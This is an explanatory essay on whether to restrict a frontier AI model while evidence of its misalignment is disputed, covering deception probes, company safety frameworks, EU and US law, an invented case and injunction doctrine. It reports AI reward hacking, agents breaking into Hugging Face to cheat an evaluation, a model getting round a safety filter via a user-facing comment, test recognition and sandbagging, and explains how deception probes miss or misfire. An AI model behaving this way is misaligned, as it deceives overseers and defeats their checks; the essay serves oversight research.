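# Interim restrictions on a frontier AI model while evidence of misalignment is disputed

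## What a disputed finding is and what an interim restriction does

An interim restriction is a limit on an AI model's training, internal use or deployment that applies only until a dispute about the model is settled. Internal use means the developer's own use of the model, for example to write code, and deployment means making it available to people outside the company. The dispute starts when a researcher reports evidence of misalignment and other competent people contest it. Misalignment is a model's tendency to pursue aims or take actions its developers did not intend, including deceiving them. Settling the dispute takes weeks of experiments, and in the meantime the company must either restrict the model or carry on as before.

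The problem is most serious for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers give these models long tasks and real software tools, and people review only part of what the models do.

### Training by reward

A frontier model is a network of simulated neurons whose behaviour depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first train the network to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning, or training by reward, in which the model attempts puzzles, programming jobs or web searches, a person or a program scores the result, and the training process adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score usually doesn't depend on how the model reached the result. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes an experiment in which researchers gave models maths puzzles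 and a file of the answers, and told them not to open the file. Ordinary reward training taught the models to open it almost every time.

Researchers call this reward hacking, and it happens outside experiments too. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents (models that act through software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation, according to Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). People can see a break-in, but cases are harder when the model's work looks fine and the only sign of trouble is in its internal computations.

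### What a probe measures

As a model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called internal activations, for every word or part of a word. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that these activations hold rich information about the computation, but that a person cannot read them directly. An interpretability finding is a claim about a model's aims or reasoning based on these internal computations rather than on the model's behaviour.

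The simplest tool for producing such a finding is a probe. Researchers collect transcripts in which a model lies and others in which it is honest, record the activations in both, and train a small classifier to tell them apart. For a linear probe the classifier is little more than a weighted sum:

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one point in the text, w is a list of weights that the probe learns from the labelled examples, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. The Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy version with three neurons. The average activations while the model processes text about cats, something like [0.8, 0, 0.35], serve as the direction for "cat". New activations that point the same way get a high score. The probe "fires" when the score passes a threshold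 the researchers choose.

That threshold deserves more attention than it gets. Papers usually lead with the AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random deceptive example above a random honest one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that looks for falsification by tool-using agents. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the falsifying runs. With false alarms on 1%, it caught 18.9%. A company that runs thousands of tasks a day may well need the stricter setting, where this probe misses about four in five falsifying runs despite its high AUROC.

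### Why competent people disagree

A deception probe learns whatever separates its two sets of training examples, which may be intent to deceive but may also be falsehood, role-play or talk about lying. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested this on two existing deception probes by feeding them text that was false or deceptive on its face but harmless in context. In one test, the model played an actor rehearsing a student's made-up excuse about a grandmother's surgery. The probes raised false alarms between 87% and 100% of the time on recitals of this kind, on sarcasm and on a game of "wrong answers only". The rate stayed below 36% on translations and paraphrases of deceptive lines. Gupta and colleagues warn that these results may not carry over to other probes.

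The *AgentDecept* result has a similar complication. Its activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed a replay of a Gemini model's actions, so whatever the probe detected cannot have been GLM-4.7-Flash's own intent to deceive.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on the other side. Researchers often build a probe's training data from a pair of instructions, one to be honest and one to deceive, and the paper argues that such pairs capture deceptive intent rather than particular content. In its experiments, the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in probe performance. But it too reports false positives on honest answers, and it advises developers to match each probe to one kind of deception.

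Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), its published report on the model, gives an example. A safety filter blocked an early version of the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then planned to leave the setting out of the script and add a comment telling the user to switch it on at launch. As it wrote the comment, internal features that researchers had labelled as evasion, secrecy and policy violation were all active, although the text mentioned none of these. A feature is a pattern in the activations that an algorithm isolates, and researchers label it by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. A second tool, which turns activations into short English descriptions, produced a far more innocent account, including the phrase "the task legitimately requires this exact pattern".

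Anthropic's researchers reconciled the two readings by suggesting that the features tracked the fact that the model was getting round a check, but did not show that it regarded this as wrong. They may well be right, but a worried colleague could reasonably reject this account, since Anthropic itself warns that the second tool can make up details. "The probe detected the topic" is still an ordinary explanation, because the company's routine screening discards alarms that go off merely because the model was reading about a concept or writing fiction about it.

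Research groups also disagree with each other. To test a lie detector properly, researchers need models whose hidden beliefs they already know, so they train some on purpose and call them model organisms. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK government's AI Security Institute built 13 of them. They found that every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these than on models that were only prompted to lie, and concluded that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

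Four months later, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) reported much better results in the same kind of setting, using probes trained on a far larger and more varied set of transcripts. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of eight models with a hidden goal, but 0.63 on a model trained to underperform at maths. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was working properly even there, because the model may not have believed it had the goal in that context; the AUROC rose to 0.93 once an example of the behaviour appeared in the transcript. A sceptic would say that this explanation conveniently excuses the probe's worst result, and it is hard to say who is right. Hollinsworth and colleagues set out to detect statements the model believes to be false and say outright that they do not aim to detect deceptive intent, so a researcher who claims to have found intent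 is claiming more than they do.

More experiments help settle a disputed finding, but they take time. Gupta and colleagues hold that a claim about a model's intent needs an intervention, in which researchers change the internal pattern and check that the behaviour changes as predicted. Anthropic did this with a feature for "unsafe and risky code" in a run where the model was searching for login credentials. Strongly amplifying the feature made the model search less, because it started to refuse the task. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased the misbehaviour and stronger amplification suppressed it. Such results also need interpreting, which is one reason adjudication, the process that decides whether a disputed finding stands, takes weeks.

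Behavioural tests may not settle whether a model is misaligned. Evaluators put the model through scenarios and look for lying or sabotage, and often they find none. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, describes how hard it is to know whether such results hold outside the settings tested. A model may also behave well because it recognises the test. In Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos Preview, 7.6% of the model's turns showed signs of such recognition, mostly unspoken, compared with roughly 0.3% of turns in a sample of the company's own coding sessions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

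Clean test results are still some evidence that a model is aligned. The same paper cites work in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of test recognition, misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mostly as help with misuse, and the effect on deception was small. Mallen himself told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal. These findings don't rule out a problem in a particular model halfway through its training.

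### The interim question

An interim decision about how to use a model calls for a different standard of proof than a final judgment about whether it is misaligned. Evidence too weak to establish that a model deceives its overseers can still be strong enough to justify keeping it off sensitive systems for a few weeks.

Gupta and colleagues spend most of their paper asking for stronger evidence, but they accept that a bare observation of behaviour can already justify monitoring and further investigation. They say the right threshold of evidence depends partly on how harmful a false positive would be compared with a false negative. They take seriously the complaint that calls for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels long after the harm was apparent. They answer that people may act on uncertain evidence as long as they do not describe it as settled.

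A company that acts before the dispute is resolved can make either of two errors. It can restrict an aligned model and lose training time, engineering work, revenue and whatever safety research the model was helping with. Or it can leave a misaligned model in use, where it may write code that other systems depend on and where further training may reinforce the misalignment. Losses from the first error appear in the company's accounts within days, but the second may go unnoticed until something breaks, especially if the model deceives its overseers. Which error to risk depends on how probable misalignment is and how much harm each error would do.

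Doing nothing is also an interim decision. It accepts the full risk of leaving a misaligned model unrestricted in order to avoid restricting a safe one, usually without anyone having to take formal responsibility. Meanwhile, reinforcement learning keeps changing the model's parameters, and Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often shifted over the later stages of training. Experiments on the model that first raised concern may therefore be of little use for judging the model that exists when the experiments finish.

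An interim restriction can be a full hold, which stops an activity, or a partial hold, which lets a stated part of it continue, such as coding work that a person reviews before it takes effect. Imposing either does not commit anyone to the view that the model is misaligned.

### An invented case

The following case and all its numbers are invented. A developer called Northmere is five weeks into a ten-week reinforcement learning run on a frontier model called Tarn. Northmere's engineers already use Tarn as a coding agent. The company also sells Tarn Chat, a version it saved before the run began, as a chat product without tools.

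Northmere's interpretability team has a probe for intent to deceive overseers, with a threshold that gives false alarms on 1% of honest tasks. The team runs it on 1,000 of Tarn's long autonomous coding tasks. False alarms alone should produce about 10 hits, but the probe fires on 40.

A second team reads the 40 transcripts and finds that 28 involve code or documents about monitoring, audits or fraud. It argues that the probe is detecting the topic, and that the remaining 12 are close to the number expected by chance. The first team replies that a model hiding something from its overseers would do so in exactly the tasks that concern oversight, so the overlap doesn't show which explanation is right.

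Behavioural tests do not settle the dispute. Tarn showed no deception in 500 test runs. Even if it recognised none of them as tests and they resembled its real work, that result is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true deception rate of up to about 0.6%. At the pace Northmere uses Tarn, that would be up to about 12 tasks a week.

| | Fixed facts of the invented case |
|---|---|
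| Training | Week 5 of 10; each week of delay costs $20 million |
| Internal use | 2,000 long coding tasks a week; a full hold costs $5 million a week |
| Deployment | Tarn Chat, no tools, 10 million customers, $15 million in revenue a week |
| Finding | Probe fires on 40 of 1,000 long tasks; about 10 expected from false alarms |
| Objection | 28 of the 40 concern monitoring, audits or fraud |
| Behavioural tests | No deception in 500 runs |
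| Time to adjudicate | 6 weeks |

Nobody has yet run the probe on Tarn Chat. Both teams agree on which experiments would settle the dispute and how long they would take. If Northmere changes nothing, Tarn will carry out another 12,000 long tasks inside the company before the results are available, and its training will finish a week before then.

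## What company policies and laws require while a finding is open

Under any leading developer's published safety policy, Northmere could probably keep training and using Tarn for the whole six weeks. These policies, which developers call safety frameworks, list the risks a company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Most of those steps depend on a model's capabilities, but Northmere's two teams disagree about what Tarn is inclined to do. The laws mostly require reports. The EU AI Act also allows the European Commission to take a model off the market, though that power does not clearly cover a half-trained model inside a company.

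### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the framework in February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

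The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 3.4 (2026), has been in force since July and sets four thresholds. A model crosses the one called "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage "if directed toward this goal". A model can meet these conditions without showing any sign of misalignment. Tarn, which handles 2,000 long coding tasks a week, might well have met them before anyone ran a probe on it.

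Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it plans to describe the capabilities and tendencies of such models, its monitoring and the overall risk. The report must cover alignment evaluations, so evidence of misalignment belongs in it. Anthropic also recommends a stronger standard for the whole industry, under which a developer would have to argue convincingly that its systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. But Anthropic writes of its industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

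The policy also covers internal use. Anthropic will publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose misalignment risks well beyond those it has already analysed in public. In a dispute like Northmere's, the 30 days might never begin, because the second team would deny that the company had determined anything. If they began on the day of the finding, the analysis would be due 12 days before the experiments finished.

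Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what happens to the model. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors. They need the approval of both bodies to go ahead only if the decision rests largely on the argument that other companies' models already create much of the risk.

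Anthropic still commits to delaying development in two situations, both involving models that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. Both commitments also depend on where its competitors stand. In other cases it "would strongly consider pausing", and its page about the policy adds that it can pause whenever it sees fit (Anthropic, 2026). Managers are therefore free to restrict a model like Tarn, but a researcher who wants a restriction can't cite a rule that requires one. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises to investigate promptly and protect them from retaliation, but continuing to use a model during a dispute is not in itself a breach.

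### OpenAI's frameworks and its 30-minute rule

The older of OpenAI's two frameworks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks dangerous capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company considered the original, written largely in 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. No replacement for the April 2025 version seems to have appeared by late November. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the April 2025 version for covering misalignment during internal deployment, but complained that it did not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

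In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European law. It includes a category for loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Here too the risk tiers mostly describe abilities. A model reaches the second of three tiers if, among other things, it can reliably evade detection and insert flaws that survive expert review. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, and it applies the framework to internal use in only "some cases", where a model might circumvent oversight.

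If OpenAI has reasonable grounds to think that the basis for its judgment that a model's risks are acceptable "has been materially undermined", it will complete a new risk assessment and then update its report on the model. Its framework does not require any restriction during that assessment. Employees can also raise concerns through the company's incident plan, under which response teams contain an incident "if necessary".

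OpenAI treats doubt about a model's capabilities much more strictly. In August 2026 it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the critical level in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused the Astra work that did not meet its stricter security requirements before making a final classification. The governance framework says that OpenAI has generally treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule that out. Neither company has published a similar presumption for doubt about a model's aims, which is the kind of doubt Northmere has.

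The closest example is an operating rule that OpenAI described the same month, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers read the model's internal activations for every token it produces, much as Northmere's probe does. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's tool use, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. Those teams must show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the affected activity if they cannot. The rule applies to reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol, and to all tool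 use by Astra.

This is an interim restriction that makes uncertainty a reason to stop, but it is narrow. The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destruction and attempts to get round safeguards. If Tarn's 40 transcripts show nothing of that kind, the alerts would close and Tarn would carry on. OpenAI uses broader evidence in training. Its *How we measure alignment* explains that the company tracks signs of misalignment across a reinforcement learning run and uses them to help decide whether to continue or modify the run. This does not commit the managers to a particular response.

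### Google DeepMind's framework

Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind prepares a safety case when a model reaches a "critical capability level". The levels for misalignment concern whether a model is aware enough of its situation, and stealthy enough, to undermine human control. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead, and a governance body in the company must accept it before release. The 2025 version extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. A finding like Northmere's would be relevant to a safety case but would not trigger one if the model was below the critical level.

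| Framework | Main trigger | Does misalignment evidence count? | Internal use | Who decides | Restriction while a finding is disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Capability, access and the reporting schedule | Yes, in risk reports | Yes, if the risk is significantly higher than before | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Optional |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Capability in three areas | Yes, in judging safeguards | Yes | Company leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | No general rule |
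| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Risk tiers and incidents | Yes, under loss of control | In some cases | Company leadership, advised by the same group | Containment "if necessary" |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Critical capability levels | Yes, in a safety case | Large-scale use of some models | Internal governance bodies | No general rule |

### Safety cases as a condition for training

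Under all four frameworks, a worried researcher has to persuade someone that there is a problem. If training could continue only with an accepted safety case, the people who want to train would instead have to show that it was safe, and their case would be incomplete until they resolved any disputed finding. Northmere's second team has offered topic detection as an innocent explanation but has not shown that it is the true one, so their argument alone would not be enough to continue training.

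On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning that moved towards such a rule but stopped short of a binding requirement. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was working on a framework to codify its practices. OpenAI doubted that safety cases for AI could be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. It also made more concrete proposals, including that developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, with set thresholds that block further progress, and that a live monitor should alert a person on call and automatically pause a run before it does harm.

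The guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment. Under them, Northmere would have to justify the remaining five weeks of Tarn's training but not the model's continued coding work. OpenAI has separate controls for internal use. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), by the company's head of global affairs, describes an alignment evaluation that Astra had to pass before more people inside the company could use it. Such a check works best before access widens, and Northmere's engineers already have access to Tarn.

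If safety cases were compulsory, it would be hard to decide how much assurance to require. If a safety case had to rule out hidden deception with high confidence, perhaps no developer could write one, given the limits that Cooney and colleagues found in current lie detectors, and frontier training would stop everywhere the rule applied. If a plausible story were enough, Northmere's second team could satisfy the rule with little work. So the rule needs to state how much assurance is enough, which AI Lab Watch complained that the Preparedness Framework did not do. It also needs a reviewer who does not depend on the training run. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called for shared norms for attacking safety cases to find their weak points, and wants those norms in place by the time developers first use a model.

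### Pachocki's proposal of common limits

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a limit that would apply whether or not anyone had reported misalignment. Developers would agree on a capability level and commit not to exceed it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. His example was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having a second system read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

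Pachocki wants to measure capability partly by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. For a test text of N tokens (words or parts of words), the calculation is:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁), and perplexity = e^L

p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so better predictions give a lower L. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's values for L, measured on text from its internal codebase that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. With natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's score is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about 2.7 equally likely tokens. A model at 0.76, or about 2.1 tokens, began to solve open mathematics problems, and Pachocki expects further major capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

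The proposal would shift the burden of proof from critics of a particular model to all developers. Nobody would need to show that a model was misaligned to keep it below the limit, and a developer that wanted to exceed the limit would first have to show that monitoring had improved. That might make disputes like Northmere's easier to settle in future, but it would do little to settle the current one. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning makes models more capable without lowering perplexity. Tarn is in the middle of reinforcement learning, so its capabilities could grow a great deal while its perplexity hardly changes. That growth would have to show up in the other measurements he wants to include.

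He also gave neither a first limit nor a starting date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) points out that laboratories train and test on different data, so they would still have to agree on how to compare their figures. Altman supported the idea, but the day after the essay appeared, Infobae found no signed agreement and no public answer from another laboratory.

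### What the law can stop

Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model when a company's documents are not enough to determine whether the company complies with the Act. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the company to reduce the risk, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". This is formally a request, but a company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

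The Commission can demand measures to reduce a systemic risk only after its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restriction and recall does not contain that condition, so the Commission could arguably use it while experiments were still under way, if it considered this necessary and appropriate. However, the clause concerns what a company offers on the market, so it could apply more easily to Tarn Chat, on which nobody has yet run the probe, than to Tarn's training or its coding work inside Northmere.

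The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show they comply with the Act, covers more of what Northmere does. Signatories agree to proceed with a model's development, release and use only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. But each company makes that judgment itself, and the Code does not clearly require it to stop while it reconsiders.

The Code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident:

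- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own parameters
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment

A contested probe result would not start any of these clocks.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closer to describing the problem. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. One such incident is when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to defeat its controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Northmere's first team thinks Tarn may be doing something like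 this, but a probe score does not show that Tarn has defeated any control, so the company could reasonably hold that it had discovered no incident and wait for the experiments.

SB 53 does not create a procedure for halting a model, but it could make a company's own rule on interim restrictions enforceable. Large developers must publish a framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A promise of interim restrictions would carry more legal weight in the document a company uses to comply with SB 53 than in its better-known policies. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework for this purpose, while OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic also has separate SB 53 compliance documents. Even if the promise were in the compliance document,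 a week's delay in training costs Northmere 20 times the maximum penalty for one violation.

New York nearly enacted a stronger law. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the text with that of SB 53, and Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline* reported that her rewrite removed key measures on potentially harmful models. The final act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, omits the ban. It requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's, but a company still reports a problem to the state only after accepting that there is one.

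Lehane names Illinois's SB 315 alongside these two laws as safeguards the states should converge on, and he does not mention a power to halt a model in any of them. He wants Congress to make safety requirements mandatory nationwide, and he wants shared standards for when development should slow or stop. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides neither, since it relies on the companies to regulate themselves and is not legally enforceable.

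### How companies have responded to outside findings

With so few binding rules, much depends on what companies do voluntarily. Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for public evidence of this in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which the Belfer Center published in November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and specialist organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard by the standards of the companies' own safety frameworks.

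The researchers judged that 179 findings met their criteria for significant risk. For each one they looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, that the company had publicly documented and explicitly attributed to the finding. They found none in 154 cases, or 86%. Of the 211 adverse findings, 40 had some documented effect on government policy, and only one led to binding action.

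The 86% figure probably overstates how often companies ignored a finding, because a company that fixed a problem quietly, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. The findings also cover many kinds of hazard, and most disputes about a model's internal computations start inside the company, where outsiders cannot count them. But an outside evaluator who reports a problem and hears nothing can't tell whether the company fixed it. Casper and his co-authors recommend formal procedures for access, response, correction and follow-up, modelled on the oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance.

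## Deciding whether to restrict before the facts are settled

Northmere has to decide whether to restrict Tarn while its two teams are still arguing, and neither company policy nor the law is likely to settle the matter. Either choice could be a mistake, so the managers should take the one with the lower expected loss.

### A threshold for acting

Let p be the probability that the finding is true, meaning that Tarn really does intend to deceive its overseers. Let h be the harm that a restriction avoids each day if the finding is true, after subtracting the cost of the restriction itself. Let c be the daily cost of the restriction if the finding is false. Leaving Tarn alone has an expected cost of p·h a day, and restricting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)·c. So Northmere should restrict Tarn when

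p·h > (1 − p)·c

Adding p·c to both sides and dividing by c + h gives

p > c / (c + h)

The right-hand side is the threshold for acting. It depends only on the ratio of h to c, so Northmere can use the rule without knowing either amount exactly. If h and c are equal, the threshold is 50%. If h is ten times c, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%, so Northmere should sometimes restrict a model that it believes is probably sound.

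The same finding can justify restricting one use of a model and not another. Northmere's coding agents write software that other systems rely on, and stopping them costs only $5 million a week, so suppose h is ten times c for internal use. Pausing training costs $20 million a week, and people can examine a half-trained model before they depend on it, so suppose the ratio there is 2. Tarn Chat has no tools and can do less damage, and suspending it would cost $15 million a week in revenue, so suppose its ratio is 1. With these ratios, which are invented like the rest of the case, the thresholds are about 9% for internal use, 33% for training and 50% for the chat product.

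### From a probe result to a probability

Northmere now needs a value for p. Suppose that before anyone ran the probe, a fair estimate of the chance that Tarn was misaligned was 5%, taking the 500 clean test runs into account. Suppose also that 80% of misaligned models and 10% of sound ones produce a result like Tarn's, with four times the expected number of hits.

The 10% differs from the probe's 1% false-alarm rate, which applies to single tasks. Chance alone would almost never produce 40 hits when 10 are expected. When a sound model produces such a result, the cause is nearly always a systematic flaw, such as a probe that reacts to the topic of oversight.

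Out of 200 models like Tarn, 10 would be misaligned and the probe would fire on 8 of them. It would also fire on 19 of the 190 sound models. Of the 27 models that set off the probe, 8 would be misaligned, which gives p ≈ 30%. Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

p = (0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.30

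With a 30% chance that the finding is true, Northmere should restrict internal use and leave training and Tarn Chat unchanged. If the finding turns out to be false, a six-week hold on the coding agents will have cost the company $30 million.

Now suppose another group builds its own probe from different data, with the same error rates, and tries it on Tarn. The odds of misalignment started at 1 to 19. Each probe that fires multiplies them by 0.80/0.10, or 8, and each that doesn't multiplies them by 0.20/0.90, or about 0.22. If the second probe also fires, the odds rise to 64 to 19, a probability of about 77%, and Northmere should then restrict all three activities. If it doesn't fire, p falls to about 9%.

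| Activity | c per week | h per week | Threshold | First result (p = 29.6%) | Successful replication (p = 77.1%) | Failed replication (p = 8.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | $5 million | $50 million | 9.1% | Restrict | Restrict | Do not restrict |
| Training | $20 million | $40 million | 33.3% | Do not restrict | Restrict | Do not restrict |
| Tarn Chat | $15 million | $15 million | 50% | Do not restrict | Restrict | Do not restrict |

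After a failed replication, p is only half a percentage point below the threshold for internal use. The inputs are too rough for that difference to matter, so managers could defend either choice.

The last row also assumes that a finding about Tarn applies equally to Tarn Chat. But Tarn Chat predates the current run, which may have caused the problem. If there is an even chance that a misaligned Tarn was already misaligned before the run, p for Tarn Chat is only about 39% after the successful replication, and Northmere should keep selling it.

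### How the answer changes with the inputs

A second firing multiplies the odds by 8 only if the two tests go wrong for unrelated reasons. Suppose the second team is right and the probe reacts to the topic of oversight. If Northmere runs the probe on another 1,000 coding tasks from the same engineers, it will probably fire again whether or not Tarn is deceptive. A new probe trained on similar transcripts might have the same flaw.

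In the worst case, a sound model that set off the first probe is as likely to set off the second as a misaligned one. The replication then adds no information, and p stays at 30%. If such a model sets off the second probe half the time, a successful replication multiplies the odds by only 1.6 and raises p to about 40%, which is high enough to stop training but not to stop Tarn Chat. A failed replication lowers p only to about 14%, so the hold on internal use should stay. Northmere would learn more by testing Tarn on tasks unrelated to monitoring or audits, where the two teams expect different results.

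The ratios matter just as much. Suppose a person already checks every line Tarn writes inside the company, while Tarn Chat can operate customers' computers. The ratio might then be 1 for internal use and 10 for Tarn Chat. At 30%, if the finding applied to both, Northmere should suspend Tarn Chat and let its engineers keep using Tarn. Small changes in a ratio can also reverse a decision. If the ratio for training is 2.4 instead of 2, Northmere should stop the run after the first probe result.

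A company will also be tempted to count only its own losses. Perhaps $10 million of the $50 million a week in harm from misaligned coding agents would fall on Northmere, and the rest on its customers and the public. If Northmere counted only its own share, its ratio would be 2 instead of 10, its threshold would be 33%, and it would leave the agents running.

### How courts act on an incomplete record

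Judges face the same problem when someone asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the trial. In 1985 a maker of surgical staplers, Hospital Products, tried to drop its distributor, American Hospital Supply. A trial judge ordered it to honour the contract in the meantime, and it appealed. Judge Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, upheld the order and reduced the decision to a formula. A judge should grant the injunction if, and only if,

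P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, Hp is the harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the order, and Hd is the harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. Replacing P, Hp and Hd with p, h and c gives the rule derived above.

Posner counted only irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later award of money could not repair. He also allowed judges to add harm to third parties to either side, so Northmere would have to consider its customers. The distributor had to post a $5 million bond, from which Hospital Products could seek compensation if the order proved mistaken. A researcher who asks for a hold on a model posts no bond, so the developer bears all the losses from a false alarm.

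The dissenting judge pointed out that the majority never assigned a number to any term in its own formula, and asked who could say what the probability of a mistake was. He feared that lawyers would start dressing up their arguments with numbers. A 1987 law review article, *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure*, called the attempt "an abomination in theory and practice". Posner had said that he meant only to set out the relevant factors and how they relate, and that they usually cannot be quantified. But the dissenting judge accepted the underlying trade-off. He wrote that when the harms on both sides are equal, the plaintiff must show that it is more likely than not to win, which is the 50% threshold for Tarn Chat.

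The Supreme Court later set a stricter test in a case about whales. Environmental groups wanted to limit the US Navy's use of sonar in exercises off southern California until it had completed a full environmental study. Chief Justice Roberts (2008), in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc*, listed four things that a plaintiff must establish:

- it is likely to succeed on the merits
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order
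- the balance of hardships favours it
- the order is in the public interest

The lower courts had held that a plaintiff with a strong case had to show only that irreparable harm was possible. Roberts rejected that standard as too lenient. He decided the case on the last two requirements, finding that the Navy's need for realistic training plainly outweighed the harm to marine mammals. He did not rule on whether the groups were likely to win.

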